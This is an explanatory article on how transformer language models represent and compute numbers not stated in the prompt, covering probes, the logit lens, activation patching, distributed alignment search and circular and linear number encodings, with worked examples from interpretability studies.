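# How transformer language models compute numeric answers from values not stated in the prompt

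## Unstated values and the tools for finding them

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one piece at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers, and they can do arithmetic on numbers they aren't given. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao proposed a good test case: add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Uranium is element 92 and Euler died at 76, so the answer is 168. All three numbers are unstated values, meaning that the model needs or produces them but they don't appear in the prompt, the text it receives.

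Gao expected language models to keep failing at such questions unless they could write out their steps, and opened a market about it on the forecasting site Manifold. This expectation turned out to be wrong. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each answered one such question correctly in all 128 tries. That question had been public for years and might have been in the training data, but Gemini 3 Pro also correctly answered 91.5% of newly generated questions of the same form.

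A model that may write a chain of thought (reasoning in text before the answer) can simply write down 92 and 76, then add the two numbers now in the text. A model that answers directly has to do all the work in its internal state before it produces the first piece of the answer. A person would divide that work into turning "uranium" into 92 and "Euler" into 76, bringing the two numbers together, adding them to get 168, and putting the result in a form the model can output. Whether a given model divides it the same way has to be tested, since it could also reach 168 by a shortcut that never represents 92 distinctly.

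### Where an unstated value can come from

Both numbers in the uranium question are operands, numbers that go into a calculation. The model learned them from its training text and stored them somehow in its weights. Other unstated values depend less on memorized facts. In "what month is six months after August?", the model has to treat "August" as 8, although the question doesn't ask for August's number.

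A prompt can also determine a number without naming it or anything that stands for it. Given "3 → 10, 5 → 12, 9 →", a reader infers the rule "add 7" and answers 16, but neither 7 nor 16 is in the prompt. Similarly, a list of four objects contains no token for "four", so the model has the total only if it keeps some kind of tally.

Intermediate values are also unstated, because the model computes them on the way to the answer and never writes them out. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model may compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Gao also posed a harder question of this sort, which asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to add 76 + 6 = 82 and then look up element 82, which is lead. Researchers call each lookup in such a chain a hop. The uranium question is easier in this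 respect, because the model can look up 92 and 76 in parallel and then only has to add them.

These origins affect what a model's output can show about the values it used. A model that prints 168 must have got the number from somewhere, but a correct answer of "lead" doesn't by itself show that the model ever represented 82, lead's atomic number, internally.

### What a transformer does between question and answer

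Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. The splits differ between models and can be odd. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The differences also affect how models output numbers. GPT-J, an older open model, keeps integers up to 300 as single tokens, so it can output 168 as one token. Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token, so its first answer token is only the "1". To produce that token, the model must have computed enough of the sum to determine that it passes 100.

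Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and at each position the network keeps a separate internal state, a long list of numbers. The state starts as a vector that stands for the token, and every layer then adds something to it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update for position $t$ at layer $l$ as

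$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the state, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. (In GPT-J, the model behind their main results, both parts work from the same incoming state. In Llama models attention adds its part first and the MLP works from the result.)

The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, but that does no processing itself. It is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different pieces of information can lie along different directions. One state can therefore carry 92, 76 and the fact that the question asks for a sum separately. A small set of directions that carries one kind of information is called a subspace.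 What a layer adds to a subspace stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head at position $t$ assigns weights $A_{t,j}$, which sum to 1, to position $t$ itself and the positions before it. The head then adds

$$W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_V h_j$$

to the residual stream. $W_V$ picks out what to take from each position and $W_O$ determines which directions it lands in. If a head at the end of the question puts a weight of 0.9 on "uranium", then most of what it adds comes from the state at "uranium", and if that state already holds 92 in a direction that $W_V$ picks up, the 92 comes along.

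The MLP (multilayer perceptron) takes in only the state at its own position, so it can add 92 to 76 only after attention has brought information about both numbers to that position. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to the residual stream's length. The hidden units between the two matrices are called neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

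The condition $j \le t$ in the attention formula is the causal mask, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. Take the prompt "The atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died is". The words "atomic number of" come before "uranium", so the network has what it needs to fetch 92 at "uranium". It can't compute the sum, 168, at that position, however many layers it has, because "Euler" comes later. It could compute the sum at "Euler" at the earliest, and only the last position, "is", has access to the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls the last position the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

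The computation also has to follow the order of the layers. A head in layer 15 takes the states produced by layer 14 as input. If that head is the one that carries 92 to the end of the prompt, then 92 has to be in place by layer 14, and the addition can't start before layer 15.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding compares the state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A forward pass is the whole computation from the prompt to the probabilities for one next token. To produce a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again, so in Qwen2.5 the "6" of 168 comes from a new pass with the "1" already in the input.

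### Reading a state

The simplest way to look for 92 in all this is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many prompts for which the right value $y$ is already clear, saves the state $h$ at one layer and position each time, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the prediction

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to $y$. The model itself doesn't change. For a toy state $(2, -1, 3)$ with $w = (10, 4, 20)$ and $b = 16$, the probe returns $20 - 4 + 60 + 16 = 92$. Real states have thousands of entries, and with that many weights to adjust a probe can fit almost anything by accident, so the score that counts is the one on prompts that played no part in the fitting. If the target is a category, such as a month or a final digit, the probe has one set of weights per category and picks the highest score. The target can also be some function of the number: Feucht,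 Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, fit probes to the sine and cosine of a sum's angle on a circle.

Probing is older than the study of arithmetic in these models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether a layer's activations held things like syntactic categories or sentence length. Researchers prefer linear probes because they worry that a more complex probe may pick up features that the network itself doesn't use (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). A linear probe can also do this, but it has less scope to.

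The logit lens needs no fitting. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, and the idea is to apply the model's own final step too early. Instead of unembedding only the last layer's state, the researcher does it at every layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "168", "92" and "76", with vectors $(3, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$, and ignore the rescaling. A state of $(1, 2)$ at some middle layer gives logits of 5, 6 and 3, which is a 71% probability for "92" and 26% for "168". If the final state is $(2, 1)$, the logits are 7, 6 and 3, and "168" leads with 72%. A researcher who saw this would say that an operand shows up first and the answer overtakes it.

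The lens gives less clear results in real models. When nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on a text that continued "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed the middle layers favoring "oreceptor" and only the last ones favoring the correct "oregressive". The post also warns that a state may hold information that cannot be read as output tokens. This is a serious restriction for numbers, because a model that prints digit by digit has no token for 168, so the lens cannot display it. Some models also give unreadable results in most layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which nothing sensible appears before layer 21, and proposes a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. Newer related tools include the Jacobian lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) describes as using the average effect of a layer's state on the top layer,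 and activation verbalizers, which are models trained to describe a state in words.

### Changing a state

Probes and lenses leave the computation alone. To find out what depends on a state, researchers interfere with it, and the most common way is activation patching, which replaces part of the internal state in one run with that from another. Lincroft and colleagues describe it as three forward passes. For the uranium question they could go like this:

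1. Run a source prompt that asks about gold (element 79) in place of uranium, and save its states. Its answer is 79 + 76 = 155.
2. Run the original prompt and record its answer, 168.
3. Run the original prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the state with the saved one from the gold run.

If the output changes to 155, the state at that layer and position carried the information that distinguishes gold from uranium. If it stays at 168, the relevant information was elsewhere at that layer. The two prompts should line up token for token so that their positions correspond. A researcher usually repeats the third pass for every layer and position. Patching the state at the word "uranium" might change the answer in early layers but not in later ones, which would suggest that attention had already moved the number to another position.

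Outputs rarely flip cleanly, so researchers need a measure of partial change. Stolfo and colleagues use the indirect effect. Let $r$ be the answer to the source prompt (155), $r'$ the answer to the original prompt (168), $P$ the probabilities before the patch and $P^*$ those after it. Then

$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right) - 1$$

Suppose the patch raises the probability of 155 from 2% to 10% and lowers that of 168 from 80% to 40%. The first ratio is 0.10/0.02 = 5 and the second is 0.80/0.40 = 2. Their average is 3.5, so the effect is 2.5. If the patch changed neither probability, the effect would be 0. The measure is very sensitive to small starting values. If 155 had started at 0.1%, the same patched probabilities would have given an effect of 50. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of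 metric and method can change what an experiment appears to show, and this sensitivity is one reason to take that finding seriously.

The direction of the patch also matters, a point Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider underrated in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a state from the wrong prompt into the right one tests whether the original state was necessary for the answer. Copying from the right prompt into the wrong one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer. In addition problems, the state for one operand can be necessary but not sufficient, because the sum depends on both. Suppose the wrong prompt asks for gold's atomic number plus Mozart's age at death, so 79 + 35 = 114. Restoring only the uranium state gives 92 + 35 = 127. A researcher who tracks only the probability of 168, the right prompt's answer, would see little change and might conclude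 that the uranium state does nothing, even though replacing it in the right prompt makes the model lose the correct answer.

Ablation, a cruder method, removes a component's contribution so that the researcher can measure how much worse the model does. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over many inputs. Suppose three components add 4, 2 and −1 to the logit for "168", for a total of 5. Setting the first to zero leaves 1. If that component adds 3 on average across questions, mean ablation leaves 4, which shows that only 1 of the component's 4 points was specific to this question. For such reasons Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled. They prefer patching to both, because a state from another real prompt tends to be closer to what the network normally processes than zeros or averages are.

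Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because in some networks other components compensate when one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they offset about 70% of the effect of the removal. At that rate, removing the 4-point component would lower the logit by only 1.2.

### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole state replaces everything in it. If the last position holds both operands, replacing its state with one from the gold-and-Mozart prompt changes both, so the result can't show whether the first operand was stored separately. A researcher would like to replace the 92 with a 79 while leaving the 76 unchanged. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace that allows this. *Addressing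 divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

The researcher starts with a hypothesis in the form of a small causal model, for instance "the network holds a first operand and a second operand, and adds them". The hypothesis predicts the outcome of every swap. With uranium and Euler as the base prompt and gold and Mozart as the source, swapping only the first operand should give 79 + 76 = 155. The search then adjusts a matrix $R$, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream, until swaps along those directions produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. Feucht and colleagues write the swap as

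$$h = h_o + R\,(R^T h_c - R^T h_o)$$

with $h_o$ the state in the base prompt and $h_c$ the state in the source. The formula takes out whatever the base state has along the chosen directions, puts in what the source state has there, and keeps the rest.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts:

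$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four input pairs. To test whether $h_1$ holds the first input, we can use $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 1)$ as the source. If it did, copying the source's value, $h_1 = 0.60$, into the base run would change the output to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false" and $h_1$ fails the test.

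This is the only one of the sixteen base and source pairs that fails, so the IIA for $h_1$ is 15/16, or 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the right output is "false" for twelve of the pairs, and a network that always said "false" would score 75%. The swap fails because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. Along the tilted direction $(0.94, 0.34)$, the state's component is exactly $x_1$: 0 for the base and 1 for the source. The swap formula therefore adds $(0.94, 0.34)$ to the base state $(-0.34, 0.94)$, which gives $(0.60, 1.28)$. The sum is 1.88, and the output is "true". Swapping along this direction gives the right output for all sixteen pairs.

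Because this search is so flexible, its results need checking. Geiger and colleagues also ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at their task. It found nothing in small networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew far larger than the input, because the search had enough random directions to choose from.

### Readable is not the same as used

A value is readable at some layer and position if a probe or lens can recover it there on new prompts. The model uses it there if changing the value, with the rest held as constant as possible, changes the output as expected for the new value. Much of the disagreement about hidden arithmetic comes from treating evidence that a value is readable as evidence that the model uses it.

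Even in tiny networks, a probe can read a value without this showing that the network relies on it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which bracket closes next in strings of nested brackets. In "([{}])" the number of open brackets after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Probes could read this depth, a count that the string does not state, but removing the directions they had found did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task. The networks did need one attention link from each closing bracket to its partner. Blocking it lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. Further interventions suggested that the depth directions still help to steer the attention.

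*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. It found middle-layer states that influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. It also found final-layer states from which a probe could easily read the count, but which no longer influenced the answer.

A sum raises a further difficulty because a linear probe can do the addition itself. If a network's state holds the two operands along separate directions, as $(92, 76)$, but the network has not added them, a probe with $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = 0$ will still return 168. The probe would also return the correct sum on new prompts, so it would pass every ordinary test.

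DAS can lead to a similar mistake. Geiger and colleagues applied it to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found a subspace that behaved, with an IIA of 100%, as if it encoded whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word, so it held copies of the two inputs rather than the relation between them.

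*Copied, Mixed or Computed* (Shalev Merin, 2026) combines two tools to distinguish a computed value from copies of its inputs. The first is minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. The second is a clamp that swaps a candidate value's directions after removing those that carry the copied inputs.

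## How activations encode written and recalled numbers

To read or replace the 92 that a model recalls in the uranium question, a researcher needs a hypothesis about how the activations encode it. The model could encode numbers along a single direction in the residual stream, with larger numbers further along it. It could also encode a number as points on several circles, where each point gives the number's remainder when divided by that circle's period. Models seem to use both forms for numbers written in the prompt. For numbers they recall from training, the direct evidence is mostly for the single direction.

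### Numbers as points on circles

A circle with period $T$ represents a number $n$ as the point

$$\text{circle}_T(n) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

Such a pair of coordinates is a Fourier feature. When $n$ increases by 1, the point moves $360/T$ degrees around the circle, and after $T$ steps it returns to its start. Its angle therefore gives the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$, but not how many times $T$ fits into $n$. In a model, the two coordinates lie along two directions of the residual stream, and other pairs of directions can hold circles with other periods.

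The number 17 has these positions on four circles:

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Point | Angle between neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | (0.48, 0.88) | 3.6° |

Only the period-100 circle distinguishes 17 from 7, 27 and the other numbers below 100 that end in 7, but it is easy to misread. The points for 16 and 18 are just 3.6° from the point for 17, so an error of 2° is enough to give the wrong number. If noise in the model's state shifts every angle by up to 10°, the period-100 circle only narrows the number to between 15 and 19. The period-10 circle still gives 7 as the last digit, because its digits are 36° apart. Only one number from 15 to 19 ends in 7, so the two circles together recover 17. This works as long as each angle is off by less than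 18°, ten times the error that the period-100 circle tolerates alone.

The circles with periods 2 and 5 tolerate even larger errors. For 17, the period-2 circle indicates that the number is odd, and the period-5 circle indicates a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Together, these imply a final digit of 7. All four patterns repeat after 100, so a model also needs a longer period or a separate record of size to distinguish 168 from 68.

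### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make in arithmetic. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, which often wasn't the last one. A model that stored only a noisy overall value would tend to miss by small amounts instead.

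Comparisons showed a similar pattern. When two numbers differed in only one digit, Llama 3 8B picked the wrong one as larger in 6% of cases for the units digit, 3% for the tens digit and 8% for the hundreds digit. It did no better with the hundreds digit than with the units digit, even though the same difference in digits is worth a hundred times as much there.

Levy and Geva fitted circular probes to look for the digits directly. The probe for each digit position is a two-row matrix $P$, fitted to bring $Ph$ as close as possible to $\text{circle}_{10}(d)$, where $h$ is the model's state and $d$ is the digit. The angle of $Ph$ gives the digit. For 17, the tens probe should return 36° (a 1) and the units probe 252° (a 7). They fitted the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third on, the probes got every digit right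 for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases did so for no more than 20%. The result is unlikely to come from tokenization alone, because Mistral reads one digit per token while Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999.

A probe that placed the entire number on one circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The models could still have such a circle, because with 2,000 points on it, neighbors would be only 0.18° apart, and even slight noise would make exact readings fail.

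The circle for the tens digit is also hard to tell apart from a plain period-100 circle. On the digit circle, 17 and 19 are both at 36°, while on the period-100 circle they are at 61.2° and 68.4°. But if we rotate the period-100 circle by 16.2°, every number is within 16.2° of its position on the digit circle, which is less than half the 36° between adjacent digits. A probe trained to find one circle could therefore succeed because the model has the other.

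Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, flipped the state along the two directions of one digit's probe. A flip moves the point to the opposite side of the circle, which should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around after 9, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model printed exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the outputs were exact or close, such as having the flipped digit off by one. An edit along a single magnitude direction produced the intended number in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore influence the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in some other form, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere before layer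 3.

### Similar codes in different models

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They broke down the embeddings of number tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer, into waves of different frequencies. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest count at which the models agreed perfectly, so the perfect agreement means little by itself, but the embeddings of other tokens that the models share didn't show similar agreement.

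To test whether the code also appears in ordinary prose, they fitted probes on sentences about times, recipes, medicine and arithmetic. The probes model a number as a sum of sine waves with adjustable frequencies. On numbers absent from the fitting data, accuracy was above 90% for most layers of six models, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. A probe fitted on all the other layers of a model decoded numbers from a held-out middle layer almost perfectly, so the code changes little across layers. The text used to fit the probe mattered more than the choice of layers. Probes fitted on prose also worked on bare arithmetic, but those fitted on bare arithmetic did not work on prose.

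Longer numbers are split into chunks of digits, one per token, so a year such as 1783 takes two tokens in Llama 3. From the last token's state in a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the sine probe recovered the chunk just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell to nearly zero for the fifth chunk back. In the same model, the tuned lens recovered at most about half of the preceding chunks, so a researcher using it alone would greatly underestimate how much of the number the state holds.

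Better sine codes also correlate with better answers. Štefánik and colleagues took multiplication and division problems that models had got wrong and added a vector to the model's state that their probe would decode as the correct result. Depending on the layer and the model, this fixed up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors. The edit shows that later layers respond to a result in this form, but it can't make models more accurate in practice because it requires the right answer in advance.

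Circular patterns can also be present without being useful to the model. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for periodic structure in the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and older word vectors. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes. But a linear probe could identify a number's remainder after division from its embedding in only some of the systems.

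Their proof that a spike isn't enough uses a toy embedding with a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, 17 maps to 35.03 and 27 to 35.06. All numbers up to 999 that end in 7 fall between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can separate the final digits. With $B = 31$, 17 maps to 66 and 27 to 97, while 21 maps to 67, next to 17. The spike at period 10 is as strong as before, because the averages for the ten final digits still differ by the same amounts. But the spread within each group is now much larger than those differences, so no linear probe beats guessing by more than about one percentage point.

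The same thing happens in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures of up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. Probes for the remainder after division by 10 scored 85 on the transformer, or about 87% correct. On an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, they scored no better than chance, even though its period-10 signal was stronger than the transformer's.

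Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping the overall frequencies, preserved the transformer's spikes but reduced its score to chance. Swapping in realistic sequences of numbers from other documents gave a score of 29. So the usable code depends on the words and other numbers that a number appears with. Models can also learn such a code by training directly on addition. If a nine-digit sum is written as three tokens of three digits each, every output token is the remainder of a sum after division by 1,000. Models trained on this task learned near-perfect codes for periods 2, 5 and 10. In base 15 the learned periods were 3, 5 and 15, which suggests that the usual ones come from our decimal system.

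Published models have the usable kind of encoding. In eight of them, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, the probes scored above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, the probes scored near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where they scored 84.

### A direction for size

Earlier research found a simpler, linear encoding. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025) gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes to predict each number's logarithm from the models' activations. The predictions had a correlation above 0.997 with the true logarithms in every layer, and more flexible probes did no better.

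A correlation of 0.999 still allows large errors here, because the numbers span about 30 doublings. If their logarithms are spread evenly over that range, the typical error is about 30%, so a probe could predict 70 or 120 when the number is 92. Zhu and colleagues found that their probes came within 1% of the first number at most about a third of the time, and of the answer at most about a fifth of the time. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions mostly reflected how many digits a number had, and later layers refined them.

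The direction does affect the output. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's state along it in six consecutive middle layers, the model gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. But they counted any larger answer as a success, so this test can't show that the direction carries an exact value.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A model can represent a number's rough size along one direction and its exact remainders on circles, and the example of 17 shows why both are useful. A linear probe can also pick up part of a large circle. With a period of 1,000, for example, the sine coordinate rises steadily for numbers from 0 to 250, so it looks like a magnitude direction over that range. In GPT-J, circles and a line combine into a helix.

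Researchers still dispute which form the calculation relies on. One of Zhu and colleagues' own experiments supports the digits. In "1234", a probe can read 123 from the state at the "3". But when they replaced that state with the one from "9999", the model calculated as if the number were 1294, so it used only a single digit from that position. Magnitude edits also failed to hit exact targets in Llama 3. Together, these results suggest that exact sums depend mainly on digit or remainder codes.

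### How a name comes to carry a number

A written 92 arrives with much of this code already in its embedding. "Uranium" doesn't, so the layers have to produce the number from what the weights store. The standard account of how models recall facts, which Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarize, has three stages:

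1. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. If the tokenizer splits "uranium" into "uran" and "ium", only the state at "ium" can reflect the whole word.
2. MLPs in the early layers add facts about the named thing to that state. For uranium these might include that it is a metal, that it is radioactive and that its number is 92.
3. Attention at the end of the prompt picks out the fact that the question asks for.

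Hochman and colleagues studied the second stage in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they froze the state at the name from some layer onward, to find the earliest layer after which the model could still answer "German". On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Then they tested which layers could be skipped at the name, by replacing the states at those layers with states from a prompt about Bill Gates and checking whether the answer stayed "German".

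Retrieval usually took several layers, but they didn't have to be consecutive. The minimal set skipped at least one layer in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen. In more than 80% of cases, the search also found a different set that worked, which was longer and ended much deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use these alternatives in undisturbed runs.

The facts in these prompts were words, so the results apply to atomic numbers only by analogy. If they do apply, no single layer turns "uranium" into 92, and removing a layer that normally helps with the lookup may leave the answer of 168 unchanged. The state at the end of the second stage also wasn't always enough to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only that state to the later layers, with Gates's states before it, Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases. A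 patch at one layer can therefore miss information that had already moved out of the name's position at an earlier layer.

### Directions for years

The best-studied recalled numbers are dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2 and fitted linear probes to predict the year of death from the activations at the last token of each name. The probes reached an $R^2$ (the share of the variation they explain) of 0.79 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.84 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy improved over the first half of the layers and then leveled off. For the other kinds of names they tested, asking for the place or date in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that models add such facts to a name's activations even when the prompt hasn't asked for them.

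A score of 0.8 is less informative than it looks because the sample covers 3,000 years. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. These predicted the year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57, without a network to process the names. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries matched Llama 2 7B. The transformer's advantage over word vectors was mostly in placing people in the right century, and none of the representations ordered people well within a century. Century-level accuracy is far too coarse for the uranium question, where the model needs Euler's age at death to the year. If the model derives the 76 from 1707 and 1783, it also needs both years exactly.

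Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested whether such directions affect what a model writes. They used a form of regression that looks for the few directions that vary most closely with the model's own answers. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional state predicted the birth year the model would give, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. They then pushed the state along one direction at a time. The unedited model correctly gave 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. As they pushed harder along one of these directions, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012, and pushes the other way gave 1882 and 1880. Across 100 people not used in the fitting, the average rank correlation between the strength of the push and the stated year was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

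The edits are imprecise, however. The answers stay level and then jump, and a push along the population direction took the German town of Zittau from 40,000 inhabitants to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Pushes along the birth-year direction also moved the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, since someone born later probably also died later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, edits for one property moved unrelated ones almost as consistently as the intended one (0.53 against 0.65 on average). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the properties may share directions for "small" and "large", which the model turns into years, meters or inhabitants depending on the question.

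A direction that predicts people's birth years can have no effect on the birth years the model gives. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared three ways to find a birth-year direction in Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. To test a direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another person's and checked whether the decade in the model's answer changed to the other person's. The three methods were an ordinary linear probe; a ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, with the penalty's strength chosen so that edits worked best; and distributed alignment search, which selects a direction only by the effect of such swaps.

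| Direction | Error when reading the year | Typical miss after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 2.7 decades |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 2.5 decades |

(The reading errors are mean squared errors on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. The misses are square roots of the reported mean squared errors.)

The ordinary probe read the years best, but swaps along its direction did no better than leaving the model alone. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the data, the weight is

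$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, which is 0 for an ordinary probe. Suppose that one direction really carries the birth year, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1. Another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001, and has a chance covariance of 0.00011, about what we would expect from 8,000 examples. The ordinary probe gives the first a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1.1, so its direction points mostly at noise. With the ridge penalty that Emneby and colleagues selected, $\lambda/n$ is 1.25, and the weights become 0.19 and 0.00009.

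Part of the ordinary probe's success was overfitting. On people it hadn't seen, its error was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe, though it still captured a good deal of information about their birth years. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, the ordinary probe was more accurate than the ridge probe even on new data, yet its direction still had almost no effect on the output. No single direction they found gives precise control over the year. Even after the best swaps, the model was typically off by 25 years.

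### Whether recalled numbers use the same code

It isn't yet known whether a model represents the 92 it recalls at "uranium" in the same form as a written 92. The birth-year studies can't settle this, because they looked only for straight directions and would have missed a circular representation. Their results suggest that the model also encodes the year more exactly somewhere. If birth years have a standard deviation of 100 years, an $R^2$ of 0.91 leaves a typical error of 30 years, but the model can answer with an exact year, such as "1902".

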